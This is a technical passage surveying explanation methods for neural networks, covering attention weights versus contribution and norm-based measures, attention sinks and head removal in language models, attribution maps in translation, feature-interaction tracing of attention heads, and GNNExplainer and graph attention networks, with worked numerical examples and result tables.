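*Attention is not only a weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced norm-based analysis, which ranks tokens by their attention weight multiplied by the length of their value vector. The length is measured after multiplying the value vector by the head's output matrix, so that it reflects what the head adds to the layer's output.

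Length alone ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by measuring how far each weighted value vector points in the direction of the output. For a token with weight $\alpha_j$ and projected value vector $\tilde v_j$, and an output $o$, the contribution is

$$c_j = \frac{\langle o, \alpha_j \tilde v_j \rangle}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

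The contributions add up to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative. Here is a made-up head with three tokens and an output of (1, 1):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value vector | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Weight × length | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Attention ranks token 3 first, although token 3 passes on the shortest vector. The norm-based ranking puts token 1 first but does not show that token 2 works against it. A token with a negative contribution can still be important, since without token 2's vector the output would be (3, 1). In their tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore rank tokens by the absolute value of their contributions.

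One experiment compared contribution weights with raw attention and two norm-based measures on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each measure, it set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. A reverse test removed the lowest-ranked tokens instead. On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both tests at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst overall. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length did.

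The main tests did not delete the sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be deleted, deleting the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately. In an ordinary deletion test, that would count as a success for attention, because its top-ranked tokens were indispensable. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead conclude that attention overrates tokens with no meaning of their own. Excluding the sinks is reasonable if the aim is to find the words that mattered, but the results then do not show that contribution weights measure every kind of influence better than attention does.

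In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received an average of 70.8 per cent of the attention but made only 14.2 per cent of the contribution. The paper gives identical figures for a smaller LLaMA model, so one set may be a copying error. For the other tokens, attention alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in contribution, attention multiplied by length for 58 per cent, and attention multiplied by the cosine for 83 per cent. Contribution is defined as the product of attention, length and the cosine, so these figures show only which factors make it vary.

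Contribution weights also describe only the output of one attention layer. They do not show whether that output affected the predicted token, or how much of a later hidden state still comes from the input word at the same position.

### Small value vectors can still matter

Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the sink's already small value vector down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. If the sink only absorbed spare attention, this should have changed very little. They attribute the rise to the vector's direction. Its cosine similarity with the value vectors of other tokens averaged about −0.2, whereas those vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another.

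Suppose the other tokens' value vectors average 1 along their shared direction, and the sink's value vector is −0.2 along it. With five sixths of the weight on the sink, the output in that direction is $\tfrac{1}{6} \cdot 1 - \tfrac{5}{6} \cdot 0.2 = 0$. If the sink's vector were zero, the output would be 0.17. The sink's small vector cancels the combined contribution of many slightly relevant tokens only because its weight is high.

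Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found that sinks also have a function in models that process video, audio and text. Since almost every position gives the sink a large weight, its value vector is added to almost every output, like a constant term. They tested this by turning the head outputs at other positions towards the sink's value vector without changing the length of those outputs. Accuracy rose on all three parts of a benchmark, but by at most 0.7 percentage points.

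They also set the largest entry of the sink's key vector to zero, which largely removed the sink pattern. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one video test and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent on another. This result is harder to interpret because the freed attention goes to other tokens. The model may do worse because it receives too much from those tokens, rather than because it has lost something the sink supplied.

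### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that, for long texts, different attention weights can give exactly the same head output. Accurately measuring what each token passes on does not remove this ambiguity, which grows with the length of the text. If value vectors have 128 entries, keeping the output fixed puts 128 conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds one more. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 weights, so they can vary in at least 871 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay positive under small enough changes in these directions.

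Contribution weights do not remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example with value vectors of 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gave the same output, but their contribution weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.8, 0.15).

### Removing whole heads

Another way to measure influence is to remove a head and see whether the model gets worse. Kadem and Zheng describe early experiments by Michel and colleagues (2019), who set the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to zero one at a time. Most heads made little difference, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

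Such tests have two weaknesses. A zero output may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so some researchers replace the output with its average over a dataset. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, just as removing only "superb" or only "moving" from a review did.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked whether attention heads with high sink scores, which give most of their weight to the first token, are dispensable. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. Removing heads with high sink scores consistently made almost no difference. Removing other heads had more varied effects, and in some cases clearly lowered accuracy.

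They then removed many heads at once, starting with the highest sink scores but sparing the first and last layers. These are average accuracies over eight multiple-choice tests, compared with Wanda-SP, a method that chooses what to remove from the sizes of weights and activations:

| Model and share removed | Intact model | Removed by sink score | Removed by Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
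| Qwen3-4B, 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.572 |

In these heads, high attention on one token seems to indicate low influence, but multiple-choice accuracy may understate the heads' influence. Llama's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55 when the heads were chosen by sink score, compared with 10.75 for Wanda-SP.

Yoo and colleagues got less consistent results with Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the model's results on two tests of audio and video understanding by 1.36 per cent in total, while removing another with a score of 0.78 worsened them by 3.91 per cent. The models and tasks differ, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but a high sink score alone does not show that a head is useless. Even where such heads can be removed, the sink token itself may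 still be needed. Sok and colleagues cite work in which leaving out the start marker substantially degraded models trained with it.

### A favourable result from translation

Attention did much better in a test of how useful an explanation is to another model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took attribution maps from trained translation models, the teachers. Each map scores every source token for every token of the translation. The researchers then trained new, smaller translation models, the students, and multiplied the attention scores in each student's encoder by the map. Multiplying worked better than adding, averaging or replacing. The student also received a map at test time, and a better translation counted in favour of the method that produced the map.

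One of the eight methods, Value Zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the hidden states at other positions change. The table gives some German-to-English results in BLEU points, which measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Marian-MT and mBART are the two teachers. In the middle column, the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one.

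| Source of the map | Marian-MT, human translation | Marian-MT, teacher's translation | mBART, human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| Plain gradient | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |

With Marian-MT, attention did about as well as Value Zeroing and better than every gradient method. With mBART, attention did much worse than Value Zeroing. When the researchers combined the maps with the student's scores in any way other than multiplying, the student did slightly worse with mBART's attention than with no map. mBART's attention gave the last source token a high weight for every target token, much like an attention sink. Value Zeroing, which depends on what a token passes on, did not have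 this problem.

These scores do not directly measure faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map using the translation the student was supposed to produce, so the map carried information about the answer, which explains why the gains are so large. Random maps and roughly diagonal ones lowered BLEU, so the student needed meaningful information, but a map can carry information about a translation without showing what the teacher relied on.

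The test may also favour attention because the student is a transformer. In a further experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to predict each method's maps. The better it identified the three highest-scoring source tokens, the more that method's maps had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Maps that look like attention are presumably the easiest for a transformer to reproduce and use.

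The comparison was also uneven because the attention maps averaged all layers and heads, while most gradient maps came from the first layer. Gradient times activation gained 4 BLEU points for German when taken from the last encoder layer instead, so part of attention's lead may be due to the choice of layer. The gains also depended on where the map was put in the student. Most maps made the translations worse when put in the cross-attention, which connects the translation to the source and seems the natural place for such a map.

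### Why a head attends where it does

An attention weight, however influential it is, does not show why the model attended to a particular word. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) give an example from the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method showed that the model had attended to the first "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word rather than another.

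The new method begins with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction that tends to be active for a recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Queries and keys are both linear functions of hidden states. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features $f_i$ and $g_j$ at the query and key positions, the attention score before the softmax therefore splits into a sum over pairs:

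$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, \big( f_i^T W_Q^T W_K \, g_j \big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms show which combinations of features drew the attention. Kamath and colleagues applied this to a similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue", which the model continues after "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs contributed strongly and independently, as in this table with made-up numbers:

| Feature at the query | "token after Mary" at the key | "name of an aunt or uncle" at the key |
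|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The score is 5.3, nearly all of it from matching "Mary" with the token that followed it and matching one aunt's name with another.

The researchers checked such explanations by changing the features. In the "Aunt Sally" text, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads compute their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, perhaps because later heads make up for those that stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

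In another example, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and another group did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In this case, the attention pattern did help determine the answer.

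The method explains a position's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. If another token scored 8 in the "Mary Sue" example, the token with a score of 5.3 would get a weight of only about 0.06. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they still have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

A head's behaviour on one text may also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention across many texts and lets researchers inspect its feature interactions or try their own sentences. One head that researchers had studied for its role in measuring line lengths turned out to do three unrelated things. It connects a line break to an earlier one, the later part of a long word to its beginning, and the last three digits of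 a year to the 1 in front. It connects the digits strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature interactions had revealed.

Another head seemed to detect places that do not belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was greater to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

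The same head was much harder to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. The feature interactions showed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. A heat map would have highlighted "a" without showing that the copied information drew the attention there.

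Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does, since many of its examples do not fit the pattern. They also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". They suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads and cannot be understood from any single head, though they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

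## How does GNNExplainer find the part of a graph behind a prediction?

Information passes between nodes along the edges of a graph, so an explanation has to identify which edges mattered. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for a few edges that are enough for the network to make its prediction. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the edge's influence. These numbers form an edge mask, which gradient descent adjusts while the network's own weights stay fixed. Bahi's 2026 survey of graph networks still includes an algorithm for explaining predictions by edge masking.

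### Messages and the computation graph

GNNExplainer applies to any network whose layers work by message passing. In layer $l$, such a network computes a message to node $i$ from each neighbour, aggregates the messages and updates the node's state:

$$m_{ij}^l = \text{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^l = \text{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^l : j \in N_i\}), \qquad h_i^l = \text{UPDATE}(M_i^l, h_i^{l-1})$$

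Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of node $i$, $r_{ij}$ is the relation between nodes $i$ and $j$, such as the type of bond, and $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. Architectures differ in which functions they use for these steps.

Take a very simple network for the molecule with the nitro group. Each atom's state is a single number, which starts at 1 for oxygen and 0 for everything else. The message is the neighbour's state, the network adds up the messages, and the update adds this sum to the atom's own state:

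| | Each oxygen | Nitrogen | Ring carbon next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The ring carbon's final state of 2 comes entirely from the two oxygens, through the nitrogen. Without the carbon-nitrogen bond, that state would be 0.

The computation graph of a node contains all the nodes and edges that can affect that node's final state. In a two-layer network, this includes everything within two steps of the node. Ying and colleagues observe that this graph $G_c$ and the features $X_c$ of its nodes fully determine the prediction for the node. The search can therefore ignore the rest of the graph, which left fewer than 100 nodes in their experiments.

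### From mutual information to a loss

Let $G_S$ be a candidate subgraph, $X_S$ the features of its nodes, and $Y$ the label, treated as a random variable whose probabilities the network supplies. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction:

$$\max_{G_S} \; \big[\, H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) \,\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5 and 0 if the network is certain. The term $H(Y)$ is constant because the network is already trained and the choice of subgraph does not affect it. Maximising mutual information therefore means minimising the other term, the conditional entropy, by finding the subgraph that leaves the network most certain of a label. A limit $K_M$ on the size of the subgraph keeps the explanation short.

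Entropy does not depend on which label has the high probability, so a search that minimizes it can choose an edge that lowers the probability of the predicted class. Suppose three edges contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the logit of that class, and the explanation may contain only one edge. Keeping a +2 edge gives the class a probability of 0.88, and the entropy is 0.37. Keeping the −3 edge gives it a probability of 0.05, and the entropy is 0.19, so the search would choose the −3 edge.

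Ying and colleagues avoid this by replacing the conditional entropy with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of one chosen label $y$. Cross-entropy is 0.13 for a +2 edge and 3.05 for the −3 edge, so the search now correctly chooses a +2 edge. The label $y$ is normally the class the network predicted, but a user can set it to another class to see what would lead the network to predict that class instead.

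GNNExplainer uses this loss to find edges that preserve the prediction on their own, which is similar to what the sufficiency measure tests for text. The loss does not directly favor edges whose removal would change the prediction.

### From subgraphs to a mask

A computation graph with 20 edges has about a million subgraphs, and one with 100 edges has about $10^{30}$, so trying them all is out of the question. Ying and colleagues instead treat the subgraph as random. Each edge is present with its own probability, independently of the others, which is known as a mean-field approximation. The aim is then to find the probabilities that minimise the expected entropy:

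$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}} \, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

This still requires an average over all the subgraphs, so they move the average inside:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S)$$

The network now runs only once, on a graph whose edges are weighted by their probabilities. An edge with a probability of 0.7 passes on its message at 0.7 of its usual strength.

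Ying and colleagues justify the exchange with Jensen's inequality, which relates the two quantities if the entropy is a convex function of the edges. For a convex function, the value at the average is never higher than the average of the values. The substitute is therefore a lower bound under convexity, although the paper calls it an upper bound, and a low value does not guarantee that the original quantity is low. For example, if a single edge adds 2 to the logit and is present half the time, the cross-entropy is 0.13 with the edge and 0.69 without it, an average of 0.41. With half an edge, the logit is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0.31.

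Convexity fails in a real network. Suppose the logit is $4 \cdot \text{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1)$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask values of two edges. The logit is 4 with both edges and 0 with either one alone. If each edge is present half the time, the average cross-entropy over the four possible subgraphs is 0.52. With both mask values at 0.5, the logit is 0 and the cross-entropy is 0.69, which reverses the inequality. Gradient descent could also get stuck. If both values start slightly below 0.5, the function is flat, so its gradient doesn't increase them, even though the two edges together would explain the prediction perfectly.

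Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, but they observed empirically that minimising this objective with suitable penalties often leads to a local minimum with a good explanation. In the peer reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer pointed out that *GNNExplainer* did not measure how well the approximation matched the original objective.

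The same reviewer objected to treating edges as independent. A prediction might depend on a path from *a* to *c* through *b* or on another through *d*. If the search gives each path a probability of one half, all four edges get a value of 0.5. The values would be the same if each edge were included independently with probability one half, so the mask cannot represent a choice between the two paths.

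### Training the mask

The mask is easier to train if its values cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. GNNExplainer therefore learns an unrestricted number $M_{jk}$ for each edge and passes it through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(M) = 1/(1 + e^{-M})$. With the usual penalties, which He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out in full, the loss is

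$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c\big) + \alpha \sum_{(j,k)} m_{jk} + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{(j,k)} H(m_{jk}), \qquad m_{jk} = \sigma(M_{jk})$$

$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the trained network $\Phi$ gives, $A_c$ is the matrix of edges in the computation graph, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. At each step, GNNExplainer runs the network on the masked graph, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$, and changes $M$ slightly to lower the loss.

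The size penalty $\alpha$ pushes every mask value towards 0 with the same force. The entropy penalty $\beta$ discourages values near 0.5, where $H(m)$ is highest. He et al. point out that the entropy penalty's gradient is zero at 0.5, where the mask values start on average, so it has no effect at first. Once a value moves away from 0.5, the penalty pushes it further in the same direction. If the rest of the loss keeps pushing an edge's mask value in one direction, the entropy penalty only speeds up the movement.

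The settings vary between implementations and affect what the finished mask means. Ying and colleagues used a size penalty of 0.005 per edge, 100 to 300 steps and a learning rate of 0.001. The software library DIG defaults to 0.001 for both penalties, 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.01. The Adam optimiser, which Ying and colleagues used, changes each $M_{jk}$ by roughly the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.001, even 300 steps can raise a mask value from 0.50 to only about 0.57. Such a mask can still rank the edges, but its values are far from the 0 or 1 that would mark an edge as dropped or kept. In one experiment, He and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure that the mask converged.

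A threshold turns the mask into an explanation subgraph. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$, then keep the connected piece that contains the node being explained. An edge outside that piece could not have affected the node, because its messages could not reach it.

The GNNExplainer paper sets $K_M$ to 10 for real data and to the size of the correct explanation for artificial data, so an explanation's size depends largely on the value the user chooses. One NeurIPS reviewer called the threshold arbitrary, and another asked how the paper could rule out that the restrictions shaped the explanations more than the network did.

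### A node with four neighbours

In a one-layer network with two classes, a node might have four neighbours whose messages contribute +2, +1, 0 and −1.5 to the logit of the predicted class. The total is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82.

If all four mask values start at 0.5, the logit is 0.75 and the probability 0.68. For an edge with contribution $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to its mask value is $-(1 - 0.68)\,c$. Here are the gradients with and without a size penalty of 0.05:

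| Contribution of the edge | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.48 |
| With the size penalty | −0.59 | −0.27 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Gradient descent raises the mask values of the +2 and +1 edges and lowers those of the 0 and −1.5 edges. The value for the 0 edge falls only because of the penalty. The value for the −1.5 edge would fall even without a penalty, because the network is more confident when that edge is removed. Both values end up near 0, so the explanation does not show that the −1.5 edge was evidence against the prediction.

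Keeping only the +2 and +1 edges raises the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.95, higher than with the whole graph. More generally, He and colleagues proved that for a network with one linear layer, when there is no size penalty, mutual information is highest for the subgraph with exactly the edges that contribute positively.

The size penalty can remove positive edges too. If every edge must be either on or off, these are the losses for some of the choices:

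| Edges kept | Probability | Cross-entropy | Loss at 0.05 per edge | Loss at 0.1 per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.82 | 0.201 | 0.401 | 0.601 |
| +2, +1 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.349 |
| +2 and +1 | 0.95 | 0.049 | **0.149** | 0.249 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.177 | **0.227** |
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Adding the +1 edge to the +2 edge lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.078, so GNNExplainer keeps the +1 edge if the penalty is 0.05 per edge and drops it if the penalty is 0.1. The network is the same in both columns, but the explanation includes two neighbours at the lower penalty and only one at the higher.

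With fractional mask values and no entropy penalty, the change is more gradual. The best mask value for the +1 edge is about 0.94 at a size penalty of 0.05 and about 0.20 at 0.1. At the penalty of 0.005 that Ying and colleagues used, even an edge that raised the logit from 3 to 3.12 would be worth keeping, so the threshold has to remove most of the edges that the explanation leaves out.

This example is a much better guide to deeper networks for predictions about nodes than for predictions about whole graphs. He and colleagues proved that the best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising the value always raises the logit, and 0 if raising it always lowers the logit. They then varied the mask values in trained networks with one to five layers. Only a small percentage of edges switched between helping and hurting in predictions about nodes, but almost all did in predictions about whole graphs.

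### Features, whole graphs and links

A prediction can depend on the nodes' features, such as the element of each atom, as well as on the edges. GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask $F$ at the same time as the edge mask. The feature mask has one value for each feature, shared by all nodes in the subgraph.

Multiplying the features by the mask would cause a problem familiar from black pixels. If an atom's charge is 0, for example, the mask cannot change it, so the charge would seem irrelevant even if the network relied on the atom being neutral. Ying and colleagues therefore mix the real features with values $Z$ drawn at random from the data:

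$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the real feature, and a value of 0 replaces it with a random one. If replacing the real charge with a random value of +1 makes the prediction less likely, the loss goes up and training raises the mask value for charge. A separate setting, 5 in the GNNExplainer paper, limits how many features the explanation may contain.

GNNExplainer explains a prediction about a whole graph by masking the combined computation graphs of all the nodes. The important edges may be disconnected, because the network pools all the node states at the end. Ying and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece, which suits a chemist looking for a single functional group but could leave out one of two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule. To explain a predicted link between two nodes, the method learns a mask for each node.

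### Prototypes for a class

An explanation of one prediction does not show what the members of a class have in common. Ying and colleagues propose a prototype, which combines the explanations of several predictions. They choose a reference node whose hidden state is closest to the average for the class and match the other explanations to its subgraph. If $A_v$ and $X_v$ are the edges and features of one explanation, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ those of the reference, they look for an alignment matrix $P$ that solves

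$$\min_P \; |P^T A_v P - A^*| + |P^T X_v - X^*|$$

The matrix matches nodes in one subgraph to the corresponding nodes in the other. Each edge in the prototype is given the median of its values across the aligned explanations. If an edge has mask values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 in five explanations, its value in the prototype is 0.8, and the low value of 0.1 has little influence.

The GNNExplainer paper combines explanations of ten predictions into a prototype for mutagenic molecules, which contains the nitro group. This requires aligning the explanation graphs, which is hard when the surroundings of the nodes vary, and the paper describes this way of building prototypes as a proposal that needs more research.

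### The planted-motif experiments

To measure GNNExplainer's accuracy, Ying and colleagues built four artificial graphs in which a node's label depends on a small planted pattern, or motif. For BA-Shapes, they generated a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses" at random, and added random edges as noise. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. BA-Community joins two such graphs and has eight classes, one for each combination of a node's role and the half of the graph it is in. The other two graphs start from an eight-level binary tree and attach either 80 six-node rings (Tree-Cycles) or 80 three-by-three grids (Tree-Grid).

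The motif's edges are the ground-truth explanation, though later researchers have questioned whether a trained network always relies on the whole motif. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, so random scores give 0.5. For example, if two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other edges score 0.6 and 0.1, the motif edge scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

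Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two simpler methods. One takes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to each edge, much like a saliency map. The other uses the attention weights of a graph attention network. These were the results:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
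| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

GNNExplainer did best on all four datasets. The paper's headline figure of up to 43.0 per cent higher accuracy comes from comparing it with attention on Tree-Grid. Compared with gradients, its accuracy is 31 per cent higher on Tree-Grid and less than 5 per cent higher on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

Other papers have not always reproduced these scores. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that GNNExplainer averaged only 0.742 on BA-Shapes, 0.714 on Tree-Grid and 0.540 on Tree-Cycles over ten runs, the last barely better than chance. In the comparison in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), however, it did best of all methods on BA-Community and was competitive on BA-Shapes. A single published score is a poor guide to how well GNNExplainer will do on a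 new problem, because the result depends on many choices, from the penalties to the network itself.

### Molecules and Reddit threads

Ying and colleagues also tested GNNExplainer on real data, including MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. In the paper's examples, GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutations. Gradients and attention missed the ring. GNNExplainer's feature mask gave high values to carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen.

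The other collection has 2,000 threads from Reddit. Each user is a node, and an edge means that one user replied to another. The network must tell question-and-answer threads from ordinary discussions. For question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which fits a few experts answering many people's questions. For discussions, the explanations tended to look like trees branching from a single topic.

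Both results are plausible, but they rest on a handful of examples. A chemist would expect a nitro group in the explanation whether or not the network used it. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for measurements on the real data. Another asked for explanations of some of a network's mistakes, since the paper recommends the method for finding errors.

### Attention weights on edges

Attention came last in every row of the results, although it seems well suited to graphs, where each weight belongs to an edge. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the plain sum over neighbours with a weighted one:

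$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(a^T [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j])\big), \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

The network learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$. The symbol $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, $\sigma$ is any nonlinear function, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Each node counts as one of its own neighbours. Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing the attention weights might help people interpret the network, as in the translation plots of Bahdanau and colleagues.

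One drawback of attention weights is that each layer computes a single weight for each edge and direction, whichever prediction someone wants to explain. Suppose a network predicts people's hobbies from their friendships. The friendship between Anna and Ben may be decisive for Anna's label and irrelevant to the label of Carla, another friend of Anna's, but its attention weight is the same in both explanations. GNNExplainer trains a new mask for each prediction, so it can give the edge a high value for Anna and a low one for Carla.

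The original attention layer is more limited still. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the vector $a$ into two halves, which turns the score into

$$\text{LeakyReLU}(a_1^T W h_i + a_2^T W h_j)$$

The part that depends on node $i$ is the same for all its neighbours, and LeakyReLU never changes the order of two numbers. Every node therefore ranks its neighbours by the same quantity, $a_2^T W h_j$. If this is 3 for Ben and 1 for Dora, anyone who knows both gives Ben the higher weight. A node's own state can change only the size of the difference between the weights.

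Brody and colleagues showed this limitation with a task in which each node must look up a value from the one neighbour that shares its letter. A graph attention network with a single head could not learn even the training examples. Their revised layer, GATv2, applies $a$ after the LeakyReLU and solved the task perfectly with up to 100 letters. GATv2 lets different nodes rank the same neighbours differently, but its weights still do not depend on which node's prediction someone wants to explain.

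Ying and colleagues made the problem worse by averaging each edge's weights over the layers, since an edge can carry information in several of them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that averaging ignores how the information reaches the node. They follow every path from an edge to the node, multiply the edge's weight by the later weights on the path, and add up the results. This resembles attention rollout in transformers.

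In their example, an edge leads straight to the target node and has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. What arrives in the second layer counts with 0.25. What arrived in the first layer has to pass through the node's connection to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The score is

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

Now suppose a more distant edge has a weight of 0.9 in both layers and leads only to that neighbour. Its information can reach the target in only one way, so its score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Averaging over layers would give 0.575 to the near edge and 0.9 to the distant one, although the distant edge's second-layer weight has no effect on this prediction.

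Shin and colleagues compared the methods on BA-Shapes and on Infection, an artificial dataset in which the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. Here all the methods explain the same network, whereas Ying and colleagues had to train a separate one for attention. These are the AUC scores for networks with three layers:

| Method | BA-Shapes, original layer | Infection, original layer | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
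|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Attention, weighted by path | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Plain gradient | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |

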